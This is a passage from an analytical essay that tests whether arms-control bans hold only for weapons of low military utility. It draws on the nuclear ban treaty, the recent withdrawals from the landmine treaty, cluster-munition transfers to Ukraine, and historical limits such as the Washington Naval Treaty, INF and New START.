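One is the harm a cheating state could do to the others. If the members of the mine treaty had secretly kept 0.1 per cent of the 55 million mines they report destroying, they would have about 55,000, which would hardly change the balance between any two armies. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). A state that hid 0.1 per cent of those would have about 12 warheads while nobody else had any, and could threaten any other country. Inspectors would have to be almost perfect, which would make C very high.

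The TPNW leaves much of this problem for later. According to the text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a possessor can join before disarming if it submits a plan within 60 days for the "verified and irreversible elimination" of its programme. In 2022, members set a ten-year limit for the destruction. The possessor would negotiate its plan with an international authority, but that authority's powers and methods have yet to be worked out. Britain, which stayed out of the treaty negotiations, correctly complained in a UN speech published by the UK government that the ban does not deal with the technical challenges of disarmament.

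The treaty also requires each possessor that joins to disarm whether or not the others do. If France joined, it would have to destroy its weapons even if Russia kept all of its own. A government that valued its weapons only as a counter to a rival's might therefore refuse to join, yet agree to disarm jointly. The five nuclear-weapon states wrote in 2018 that they want a world without nuclear weapons "with undiminished security for all". They may not mean it, but their refusal to join the TPNW doesn't show that they are lying, because joining would not guarantee that their rivals disarmed too.

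Only nine states have nuclear weapons. This should make an agreement easier, but it means that every holdout matters. The sponsors of the mine treaty could go ahead without Russia and still get rid of tens of millions of mines, whereas the TPNW's members have no warheads to destroy.

The TPNW is weaker evidence for the low-utility claim than it first appears, because possessors have four reasons not to join: they value nuclear weapons highly, they fear being cheated, their rivals would not follow, and their allies object. We cannot tell from one treaty which of these reasons is decisive.

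### Do the weapons work?

Some scholars also doubt that nuclear weapons are as useful as their owners believe. John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the United States and the Soviet Union would have avoided a third world war even without them. Both countries had just fought the second, were fairly content with what they had won, and knew that even a conventional war between them would be ruinous. He compared nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth floor and conventional war to a jump from the fifth, which is less frightening but which people who want to live will still avoid.

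Robert Jervis replied to Mueller that leaders have often started conventional wars because they expected to win quickly and with few losses, and some of them were right. They would find it much harder to expect this of a nuclear war, because the enemy could destroy their cities even while losing on the battlefield.

The atomic bomb got its reputation from Japan's surrender in August 1945. Ward Wilson argues in *Five Myths about Nuclear Weapons* (2013) that Japan surrendered because the Soviet Union entered the war. American bombers had already burned more than sixty Japanese cities without forcing a surrender. Japan's leaders did not meet to discuss surrender until 9 August, three days after Hiroshima but within hours of the Soviet attack. The emperor blamed a "new and most cruel bomb" when he announced the surrender, but Wilson thinks this was a face-saving excuse. Historians still disagree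 about how much each event contributed.

Wilson also lists occasions when deterrence failed. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, although it was widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Defenders of deterrence can plausibly answer that nuclear weapons are mainly for protecting a state's survival, which neither attack threatened. But if so, the weapons protect less than their possessors suggest in their broader statements.

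In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation alone cannot explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, when the enemy had none to fire back. She argues that American leaders had come to regard using them as wrong or unthinkable. If she is right, the weapons are nearly useless for fighting or coercing weaker states. They could still deter a nuclear attack, because an enemy need only believe that a leader might break the taboo after losing a city.

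If Mueller and Wilson are right, nuclear weapons have little military utility, yet no possessor has joined the ban. That would not refute the low-utility claim if the claim concerns what governments *believe* they would lose, but it would give campaigners the same opportunity that Petrova and Price describe for mines.

The opening is much narrower for nuclear weapons. Officers could check whether mines had decided battles, and a government that gave them up in error could have bought more. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons. The best evidence for deterrence is that a particular war did not happen, which several theories explain equally well. A government that wrongly dismissed deterrence might only find out when it was attacked, so even an official who thought Wilson was probably right could reasonably decide to keep the weapons as insurance. Campaigners would answer that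 keeping them risks destroying everyone. The TPNW's members objected in their March 2025 declaration, quoted by MeteoWeb, that deterrence depends on a nuclear risk threatening the survival of all.

### Stigma over decades

Supporters of the TPNW say they never expected possessors to join early. They expect the stigma to spread first among states without the weapons, then among banks, voters and allies, until possessors find the weapons too embarrassing to defend. If they are right, B would grow slowly, and the number of possessors that have joined after nine years would be a poor test of the theory.

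There are precedents for slow progress. States banned the use of poison gas in 1925 but did not agree to destroy their stocks until 1993. France and China stayed out of the NPT for 24 years before joining in 1992. The second precedent is less encouraging because the NPT lets them keep their weapons while they pursue disarmament.

Some evidence suggests that the TPNW has begun to put pressure on nuclear-weapon states and the companies that make their weapons. The Dutch pension fund ABP announced in 2018 that it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons. In their joint statement, the five nuclear-weapon states denied that the ban contributes to customary international law, which can bind states that never signed a treaty. They also urged other governments to think hard before supporting it. They would not have needed to respond this way if they considered the treaty harmless, although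 they may also have worried, as they claimed, that it would weaken the NPT.

Most of the recent evidence points the other way, however. If stigma reaches the nuclear powers last, support for nuclear weapons should weaken first among the allies under their umbrella. Germany and Norway sent observers to the TPNW's first meeting in 2022, but both stayed away in 2025. Since then Macron has proposed strengthening France's nuclear posture, and Britain has welcomed the idea. New START expired in February 2026. Public opinion may not be much of a barrier either. In a study published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described an imaginary war with Iran to a sample of Americans, and more than half approved of a nuclear strike on a city that would save 20,000 American soldiers.

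None of this proves the stigma theory wrong, because its supporters have not said how long stigma should take to work. They could make the theory easier to test by naming earlier signs to look for. An American ally joining the treaty while keeping its other defence ties, or a possessor cancelling a new weapon and citing the treaty, would be good evidence for the theory.

### States that gave the weapons up

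Several governments have given up nuclear weapons or the chance to build them, and so had to weigh the loss. South Africa went furthest, building six bombs in a programme that began in the 1970s. President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled, took the country into the NPT in 1991 and revealed the programme in March 1993.

De Klerk told parliament that the bombs were a deterrent against a Soviet-backed threat in southern Africa. South Africa did not plan to use them. If the threat grew serious, it would tell a major power such as the United States about them in the hope of getting help. By 1990 Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was independent and the Cold War was ending, so there was little left to deter. Disarming also helped end South Africa's isolation. Many observers suspect that the white minority government also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to its successor. On each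 of these explanations, U had fallen before de Klerk acted.

Mabhongo drew a broader lesson from his country's experience, arguing that nuclear disarmament is achievable, according to Jiji Press' *Chair of Nuke Ban Treaty Review Demands Political Leadership*. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told reporters that humanitarian concerns have guided the country's disarmament policy since it became a democracy, Africanews reports. Those concerns may well explain why South Africa joined the TPNW, but it had given up its bombs long before. Its experience shows that a state can disarm once the danger has passed, which is consistent with the low-utility claim.

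When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Soviet nuclear weapons remained in Ukraine (about 1,900 long-range warheads), Kazakhstan (about 1,400) and Belarus (about 80). Russia had taken all of the weapons back by the end of 1996. Although these arsenals were among the largest in the world, they are weak evidence against the claim that states only give up weapons they do not need, because Moscow kept control of the launch codes. To have a usable arsenal, Ukraine would have had to take over the weapons, replace the codes and build an industry to maintain the warheads, while its economy was collapsing and both Washington and Moscow opposed it.

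So Ukraine gave up weapons that it might have turned into a working deterrent, and in return it received fuel for its power stations, American money for dismantling missiles, and the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. The historian Mariana Budjeryn adds that the NPT shaped the choice. Because the treaty did not allow for a new nuclear-armed state, keeping the weapons would have made Ukraine an outcast just as it was seeking recognition. This is some of the best evidence that a treaty can discourage a state from keeping nuclear weapons, but Ukraine was new and poor and did not yet control the weapons.

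Many more governments renounced the option under the NPT before they had a bomb, and their reasons varied. South Korea started a secret programme in the early 1970s and ratified the treaty in 1975, after the United States warned that its protection was at risk. The American guarantee, which the NPT allowed, lowered U by serving as a substitute for a bomb. Sweden had studied a bomb for years, but by the 1960s its officers had begun to doubt that one was worth the money it would take from conventional forces. Argentina and Brazil come closest to reciprocity. They were rivals with nuclear programmes, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities. Both joined the NPT later that decade. The inspections meant that they didn't have to trust each other's promises, and neither faced much danger of war by then.

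The TPNW offers states under a nuclear umbrella less than the NPT did, because it bans the allied nuclear guarantees that persuaded South Korea and others to forgo their own weapons. A government that gave up such a guarantee to join the TPNW might decide that it needed its own weapons, although acquiring them would breach both treaties.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, despite its promises in Budapest. Nobody can know whether nuclear weapons would have prevented this, but other governments may conclude that written assurances are a poor substitute for a deterrent. The three post-Soviet states have since taken different approaches to nuclear weapons. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out hundreds of nuclear tests, joined the TPNW and now campaigns for it alongside South Africa, as ICAN's *At the UN* (2026) describes. Belarus agreed in 2023 to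 host Russian nuclear weapons. Ukraine has sought to join NATO, which would put it under the American nuclear umbrella.

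## Members that left or suspended the bans when the threat grew

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also tested the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which most European members had joined when a land war seemed remote. If members stay in a ban because the weapon has little military use, they should leave once it becomes more useful to them, whereas most should stay if they are motivated by stigma or respect for the law.

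Eight members of the Mine Ban Treaty had a land border with Russia when it invaded Ukraine. Five of them (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) have since left, and Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty. The other two, Norway and Russia's ally Belarus, remain members. None of the treaty's more than 150 other members has left.

### The exits

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025*, they wrote that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased". They wanted their forces to have "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending the alliance's eastern flank. Two weeks later Finland's prime minister announced that his government was also preparing to leave. He said Finland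 faced no immediate military threat but wanted more ways to prepare for a changing situation.

| State | Gave notice | Left | Plans for anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | None announced |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Develop or buy |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Produce |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | 1 million, with production from 2028 |
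| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Almost 15 million, with production possibly from late 2026 |

Boursorama notes that these were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history. The five governments' earlier public statements gave little sign that they would leave. All five had regularly voted for the UN General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the treaty. In October 2024 Finland joined the other Nordic countries in reaffirming its commitment, less than six months before its prime minister's announcement. That December, 173 states voted for the resolution, the most since the series began in 1997. Such support requires almost nothing of a government, so it is weak evidence of what the government will do when it feels threatened.

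Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, the first member to do so. Its officials argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not rule out weapons that Russia was using. At least 47 countries condemned the decision, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had never joined the convention.

### What their armies had advised

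The armies of at least three of these countries had said they could manage without the mines. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces studied whether to leave the treaty and advised against it. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, told Latvian television that the army had more efficient modern weapons with the same or greater effect. He said that mines were a small addition to other barriers and of little use against mechanized infantry, and that troops had to watch minefields day and night. The ICRC and Biddle had raised much the same objections in the 1990s.

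Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was "currently no need" to leave. The Finnish Defence Forces had written in 2022 that they did not consider the mines a critical and necessary capability. Finland's government completed a new review in March 2025 but did not publish it.

The four ministers made their recommendation only three months after Merilo spoke, which makes it harder to attribute the exits to armies discovering a pressing need for mines. The timing does not refute the low-utility claim, since low utility could be necessary for a successful ban without being enough to make it last.

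The treaty's rules on withdrawal may explain part of the gap. A state has to give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the six months are up, it remains bound until the war ends. A government that gives notice only when it needs mines is therefore too late. Merilo's word "currently" and the Finnish prime minister's remark that there was no immediate threat are both consistent with leaving as a form of insurance. In the joining rule, U would then include what mines might be worth in a war that may not happen.

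Confidence in the United States had also fallen between December and March. Early in March 2025 the Trump administration briefly suspended military aid to Ukraine, and many Europeans wondered whether the United States would defend them. Losing faith in an ally raises U even if a country's own weapons work no better. This may have influenced the ministers, but that is conjecture, since they did not give it as a reason and would have had good cause not to say it publicly.

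The governments said openly that they were sending a message. Their statement presented the decision as proof that their countries would use every necessary measure to defend themselves, and the three Baltic states all gave notice on the same day. A government can send that signal to Moscow and to its own allies even if the mines add little to its defences. This explanation fits Estonia best, because it left without announcing any plan to acquire mines, and Poland worst, because 15 million mines are far more than a signal requires.

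### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not withdraw in the ordinary way because it was already at war. On 18 July 2025 it notified the United Nations that it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the treaty until the war with Russia ended.

The bill's explanatory note relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state suspend or leave some treaties after a "fundamental change of circumstances". Ukraine argued that it had accepted the mine ban while relying on Russia's promises in the Budapest Memorandum, which the invasion had broken.

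The International Campaign to Ban Landmines rejects this reasoning. The treaty prohibits mines "under any circumstances", does not allow reservations and has no provision for suspension, so a state that joins it must expect to be bound in wartime, even in a war it did not start. The campaign also argues that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out the change-of-circumstances defence during armed conflict. This argument is weaker, because Article 73 only leaves open the questions that an outbreak of hostilities may raise. At a meeting in December 2025, which Ukraine did not attend, the other members sided with the campaign on the main issue. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), they affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation".

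Ukraine's forces had probably broken the treaty long before the announcement. Researchers documented rocket-delivered mines around Izium in 2022, while Russia occupied the city. Ukraine says it is still investigating. The mines were of a type that Ukraine held in large numbers. Its deadline for destroying its anti-personnel mines had passed in 2010, but by 2020 it had destroyed more than 3.4 million and still had almost as many left. If it had met the deadline, its army would have had far fewer mines ready to use when Russia invaded.

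By 2025 some Ukrainians involved no longer saw a need for excuses. The deputy director of a Ukrainian demining centre told *Le Monde* that moral considerations "have no place when defending oneself". The government was more careful. It made a legal case for the suspension, set out criteria for ending it and did not renounce the ban. Most of Ukraine's European backers belong to the treaty, so it had reason to present the suspension as an exception rather than a change of mind. The stigma affected how Ukraine explained its conduct, but did not stop it from using mines.

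### Whether mines slowed the attacks

Poland's government cited Ukraine's experience when it withdrew from the anti-personnel mine ban. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International objected that at no point in the withdrawal process had anyone presented data showing that these mines had held back Russian troops. Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu*, which quotes him, adds that military experts credit a series of defensive barriers instead. A Washington Post report carried in the Daily Herald, *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, says Ukraine has used tens of thousands of mines to hinder the Russian advance, but doesn't say how much difference they made.

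Minefields as a whole almost certainly slowed attacks. In the summer of 2023, Ukrainian brigades with Western tanks tried to break through Russian lines in the south and got stuck in deep minefields, where Russian artillery, helicopters and drones could hit them. Engineers who tried to clear a path on foot risked stepping on anti-personnel mines, so these mines hindered clearance, as armies had always claimed they would. But the mines that stopped the tanks were mainly anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows.

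The case for anti-personnel mines became stronger when Russia changed its tactics. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine. The official reason was the change of tactics (The Moscow Times, 2024), and the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, explained that Russian attacks now began with infantry on foot rather than armoured vehicles. Biddle's study had found thirty years earlier that the mines were valuable mainly against this kind of attack. In April 2025 a Ukrainian unit posted footage that appeared to show it dropping mines from drones to keep Russian soldiers from infiltrating its positions.

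Drones also remove some of the mine's old weaknesses. Soldiers no longer have to walk into a minefield to replenish it, and a drone can watch it in place of a guard. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines cites a social media report that a Russian drone scattered 26 small mines on a Ukrainian road near dusk in September 2024, that a truck lost its tyres on them that night, and that a drone bombed the abandoned truck the next day.

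Yet a drone that can find and hit soldiers may also make the mines unnecessary. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, argued in 2025 that those who want the mines back overlook how radically land warfare has changed. Drones could therefore make mines more effective than in 1997 while reducing what an army loses by giving them up. A good estimate of the mines' value would compare similar stretches of front with and without them, but this is hard in Ukraine because both armies use anti-personnel mines and Russia alone has laid at least 13 types.

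### New mines and old cluster shells

The countries that left have quickly expanded their plans. In March 2025 the press reported that Poland was considering 1 million landmines for its borders with Russia and Belarus. By November 2026, according to The National, it intended to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from Polish manufacturers. That is more than a quarter of the number the treaty's members have destroyed since it began. Poland's borders with Russia and Belarus are a little over 600 kilometres long, so spreading the mines along them would put more than 20 on every metre. Officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies.

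Finland's plan for 1 million mines would almost exactly replace the stockpile it finished destroying in 2015. According to an account on ReliefWeb, Finland and Poland both delayed joining until 2012, partly to be sure that their armed forces had alternatives. Both governments evidently no longer think those alternatives are enough. Lithuania has held talks with Poland and Ukraine about producing mines.

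Ukraine has gone further than any of them by producing and using mines while still a party to the treaty. Small workshops make some of its mines. One type is 3D-printed, and another drops from a drone and throws out four tripwires. In 1997, an army that had destroyed its mines needed factories to replace them. If a unit near the front can now make its own, destroying stockpiles protects other countries less than it did then.

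American policy on mines has changed several times, mostly for reasons other than the threat. The 2020 policy let commanders use mines anywhere in the world, as the Quaker lobbying group FCNL (2021) explains. President Biden restricted them to Korea again in June 2022. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographic limits again, calling mines a "force multiplier", the phrase the US Army had used in the 1990s. Each decision reversed the policy of a president from the other party, and the military value of mines can't have changed so closely in step with elections.

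Biden's transfers to Ukraine are different, because he made an exception to his own policy in response to events on the battlefield. They were the first American exports of anti-personnel mines since 1992. His administration said the mines were "non-persistent", meaning they stop working after a set time. Critics replied that deminers still have to treat every one as live. This emphasis on non-persistence suggests that the stigma still mattered in Washington, but the decision probably weakened it elsewhere. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch said that Biden's transfers, together with Hegseth's policy, helped "open the door to proliferation by other countries". Within five months of the first transfer, the five European governments announced their plans to leave, although nobody has shown that the transfers influenced them.

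With cluster munitions, the main change was that the substitute became scarce. When Biden agreed to send them in July 2023, he said that Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells and that the United States was low on them too. Dullum had found in 2008 that ordinary high-explosive shells could do much of the same work, but an army can only rely on them if it has enough. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2023* (2023) describes a public outcry over the decision. Congress had banned such exports every year since 2009, but the law let the president override the ban for security reasons. Biden had approved at least seven transfers by October 2024.

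In August 2026 the State Department told Congress that it was prepared to let Türkiye send Ukraine almost 50,000 more American-designed rockets, missiles and shells. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) counts over 10 million submunitions in the package. If one in ten failed to explode, as M85 submunitions did in Lebanon, they would leave about a million duds. Most of the package is shells for a howitzer that the US Army retired in 1994. These weapons are much more valuable to Ukraine, which wants them to hold off an invasion, than to Türkiye, which wants to get rid of them to save money.

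Euromaidan Press' *Türkiye wants to send Ukraine old US-made cluster munitions* argues that blocking the deal would restrict Ukraine's supply but not Russia's, because only Ukraine depends on partners who can refuse. Russia has fired cluster munitions made in North Korea, and Israel has resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Defense Department, according to Mines Action Canada. None of these countries belongs to the convention, so their behaviour shows that the weapon still has buyers but gives little evidence about whether the convention restrains its members.

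### Members that stayed

The Mine Ban Treaty still has 162 parties, and its members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. These totals are weak evidence against the low-utility claim, because most of the parties do not expect an invasion. Two of the three newest members, Tonga and the Marshall Islands, are Pacific island states with no land borders. Members that stayed despite a serious threat are stronger evidence.

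Norway borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it has stayed in the bans. It was one of at least 22 members that expressed concern about the exits, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Norway may be more attached to the bans than its neighbours are, because it hosted the 1997 negotiations on mines and led those on cluster munitions. But it also has less use for mines, since its border with Russia is under 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, while Finland's is about 1,300 kilometres long.

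Finland's history is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the low-utility claim. Finland stayed in the treaty while it was outside NATO and began to withdraw in 2025, two years after joining the alliance had given it more protection. Either the war in Ukraine raised the perceived value of mines by more than NATO's guarantee lowered it, or membership made Finland more eager to show that it could defend the alliance's longest border with Russia.

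Lebanon joined the ban in 2026, during a conflict, and could not leave the treaty until the fighting stopped. The campaign's director, Tamar Gabelnick, presents the decision to join as proof that a threatened state can still choose the ban. But mines would have been little help against Israel's air force, and Lebanese civilians were already living with mines and unexploded bombs from earlier wars. Lebanon therefore had more to gain and less to lose from membership than Poland did.

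Thailand's conduct is the best evidence that a treaty can restrain an army during a conflict. Thailand belongs to the Mine Ban Treaty but not to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. In July 2025 mines injured Thai soldiers on the Cambodian border, and Thailand accused Cambodia, also a party to the mine treaty, of laying them. Cambodia denied it, but a British mine expert judged from photographs that the mines had been in the ground for no more than a few months. Four days of fighting followed. Thailand fired cluster munitions into Cambodia that year, but the campaign's list of mine users does not include Thai forces. Thailand instead took its complaint to the UN Secretary-General under the mine treaty's procedure.

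In the same dispute, the Thai army used the weapon it had not renounced and apparently refrained from using mines, which it had renounced. The comparison is imperfect because the two weapons do different jobs, and Thailand may have had no need for mines. If Cambodia did lay the mines, then a member also broke the treaty when it found them useful.

Members of the cluster convention have a better record of compliance. UN News (2025) reports that ten countries used cluster munitions in the convention's first 15 years, none of them a party. Britain and France fought in Libya, Iraq and Syria during that time, so some members had occasions to use them. Their enemies were much weaker, though, and neither country had to defend its own territory. No member of the convention has yet had to fight for its survival, as Ukraine, a member of the mine ban, has.

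### Whether leaving was costly

If stigma keeps states in a ban, leaving should damage a state's reputation. The five governments that left the mine treaty seem to have suffered little such damage. At their December 2025 meeting, the remaining members expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak. Some delegations said they understood the security concerns, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines itself described the public reaction as relatively muted. Many governments saw the five as possible victims of Russian aggression, which made them difficult to shame. A state without such a threatening neighbour might have received harsher treatment.

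We also can't count the five exits as five independent tests. Four governments decided together, the fifth followed within weeks, and all five faced the same adversary as members of the same alliance. For each, the threat, the expected value of mines, doubts about Washington and the wish to signal resolve all increased at about the same time. With Norway as the only close comparison, nobody can work out how much each factor mattered.

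Finland may provide better evidence, because it does not plan to start making mines until 2028, and the war in Ukraine might be over by then. If the danger recedes and Finland cancels the order or rejoins the treaty, that would suggest it left because of the threat. If it builds the mines anyway, either its army now considers them more useful than it did before, or the stigma has faded so much that the government faces almost no criticism for keeping them.

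## Limits that states accepted on weapons they valued

Several times in the last century, rival states limited weapons that were already central to their war plans. They capped their battleships, scrapped whole classes of nuclear missile and, on some accounts, gave up poison gas even though it worked. Such limits should be very rare if governments abandon a ban once they need the weapon, so these cases are the best evidence against the strict form of the low-utility claim.

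### Battleships

In 1922 navies measured their strength in capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. That year the Washington Naval Treaty limited the tonnage of these ships for Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the five governments wanted to avoid an arms race that would exhaust them without giving anyone a lasting lead. The United States gave up eleven capital ships it had begun to build. It also promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which made a smaller fleet easier for Japan to accept.

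Nobody inspected the shipyards, but the British Admiralty expected to hear soon "from one source or another" if a rival started a battleship (quoted in Coe and Vaynman 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*). Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so other navies would have had time to respond. Spies could miss small excesses in tonnage, but the Admiralty did not think these mattered much.

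The same powers also discussed limits on air and land forces but reached no agreement. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers, so only inspectors on the ground could have checked such limits. Britain refused to admit inspectors because its stocks of some war materials were dangerously low. It had promised to defend France against a German attack, and French inspectors who saw the shortages would have stopped believing the promise.

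The naval limits show that states will restrict a weapon they value highly if their rivals do the same and everyone can see the result. But each navy kept most of its battleships, and the ratio roughly preserved the existing balance, so the loss in relative strength was small. The navies also shifted money into cruisers, whose numbers were not limited until a second treaty in 1930. Japan had long resented its lower ratio and let the limits expire at the end of 1936, after 14 years. It then built the battleship *Yamato* and hid the size of its guns, so capital ships were perhaps harder to monitor than the Admiralty had believed.

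### Inspections that reveal too much

Britain's fear of inspectors is an example of a general problem that Coe and Vaynman model mathematically. One state could arm, and another wants to prevent it. Both would gain from a deal in which the first stays unarmed in return for concessions, because arming is expensive and so is responding with a matching build-up or an attack. In each period, however, the first state can try to arm secretly at a cost of k. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and the other side then finds out. If it fails, the other side detects it with probability τ. Once the other side discovers the cheating, the first state loses the rewards of the deal.

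If we leave out a small discount for the future, the first state keeps to the deal when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

S is what the two states save by not arming or fighting, so it is the most that the other state can offer as a reward. G is what the first state would gain by arming successfully. The left-hand side is the reward the first state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is the net gain it can expect from cheating.

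The more valuable the weapon, the higher the chance of detection needed for the deal to hold. In an invented example, λ is 0.2, k is 0.5 and S is 10. If G is 30, the deal holds as long as the other side has at least a 44 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the weapon is more valuable and G is 45, the chance has to be at least 81 per cent.

Spies and satellites may be enough to reach the required level. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement that relies on them a closed deal, such as the naval treaty. If they are not enough, the first state has to admit inspectors, which makes it an open deal. Inspectors raise τ, but they may also learn where the state keeps its other weapons and how to attack them. If they learn too much, the other side will gain more by exploiting the information than by honouring the agreement. Suppose the first state can safely allow inspections that detect at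 most 60 per cent of failed attempts. It can then make a deal about the weapon with a G of 30 but not about the one with a G of 45, even though both sides would gain from either deal.

Coe and Vaynman's model partly supports the low-utility claim, because a more useful weapon needs closer monitoring. But it also implies that low utility is not strictly necessary. If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however valuable the weapon. Coe and Vaynman add that a limit of a hundred nuclear warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads would matter less. That is one reason the superpowers could agree on ceilings while no nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

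Iraq in the 1990s is a stark example. The United States could be sure that Iraq had no banned weapons only if inspectors could enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that hid his weapons programmes. That office was also in charge of his personal safety, and the CIA was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, but he had suspended the programmes by 1996, though he planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

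### Missiles and missile defences

The United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces in 1964 but failed to agree. In 1972 they agreed to a similar freeze, known as SALT I. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each country count the other's missile silos without its permission.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of the same year limited each side to two sites with defences against incoming missiles, and two years later they reduced this to one. Each side again relied on its own satellites to check compliance. A defence that worked would have been very valuable, since it might have let its owner strike first and survive the retaliation. But the interceptors of 1972 would probably have failed against a large attack, and adding warheads cost the attacker less than stopping them cost the defender. The American programme had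 also survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969. *The Purposes of Arms Control* finds that the Nixon administration wanted several things from the treaty, including stability and an advantage over Moscow. Nixon may have traded away a system that Congress would not have paid for. The treaty lasted for 30 years, until the United States left it in 2002 because it wanted a defence against missiles from North Korea and Iran.

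The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a better counterexample. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them, more than two-thirds of which were Soviet. Both had deployed these missiles within the previous dozen years, at great expense and, in western Europe, despite huge protests. NATO had deployed its missiles because it thought its other weapons were an inadequate answer to the new Soviet ones.

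Satellites could not reliably track truck-mounted missiles, so verifying this agreement required access on the ground. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to American stealth technology. In the second round of talks the Americans asked to monitor only one missile factory, using a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Some cheating would have been possible, but both sides decided the risk was tolerable.

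In Coe and Vaynman's account, a better method of inspection made this agreement possible. The order of events fits that account, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race. His government then concluded that its generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections, and it might not have done so if it had not wanted a treaty. Vaynman's later work gives some weight to domestic politics. In her 2026 book, summarized in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she argues that uncertainty caused by events such as a change of leader can make arms control between adversaries possible.

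The INF Treaty also left both sides with substitutes for the missiles it banned. Either side could still put missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft, and its longer-range missiles could reach many of the same targets. Russia began to complain in 2007 that the treaty did not bind China. Its tests of a banned missile became known in 2012, the United States formally accused it of a violation in 2014, and both countries abandoned the treaty in 2019. The institute that Gray and Payne co-founded complains that the United States typically keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped (NIPP 2026). The United States did this for at least the last five years of the INF Treaty.

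### New START and its end

The 1991 START treaty went beyond SALT's ceilings by requiring the superpowers to cut their long-range nuclear forces. A successor signed in 1993 never took effect, and a brief 2002 treaty had little monitoring. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) lists other terms, including a limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers and up to 18 inspections a year by each side.

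The treaties that reduced American and Russian nuclear arsenals are weak counterexamples to the claim that bans succeed only on weapons of low military utility. Both governments valued nuclear weapons, but the warheads they gave up added little military capability. A state with 1,550 deployed warheads can destroy any enemy almost as thoroughly as a state with 3,000. The treaties show that rivals will agree to give up weapons they can spare, but not that either side would have given up its last few hundred.

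Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. From then on, each side had to rely mostly on its own intelligence. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the main limits if the United States did too, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In May, negotiators at the NPT conference dropped a call for the two countries to begin talks on a replacement, Geo News reported.

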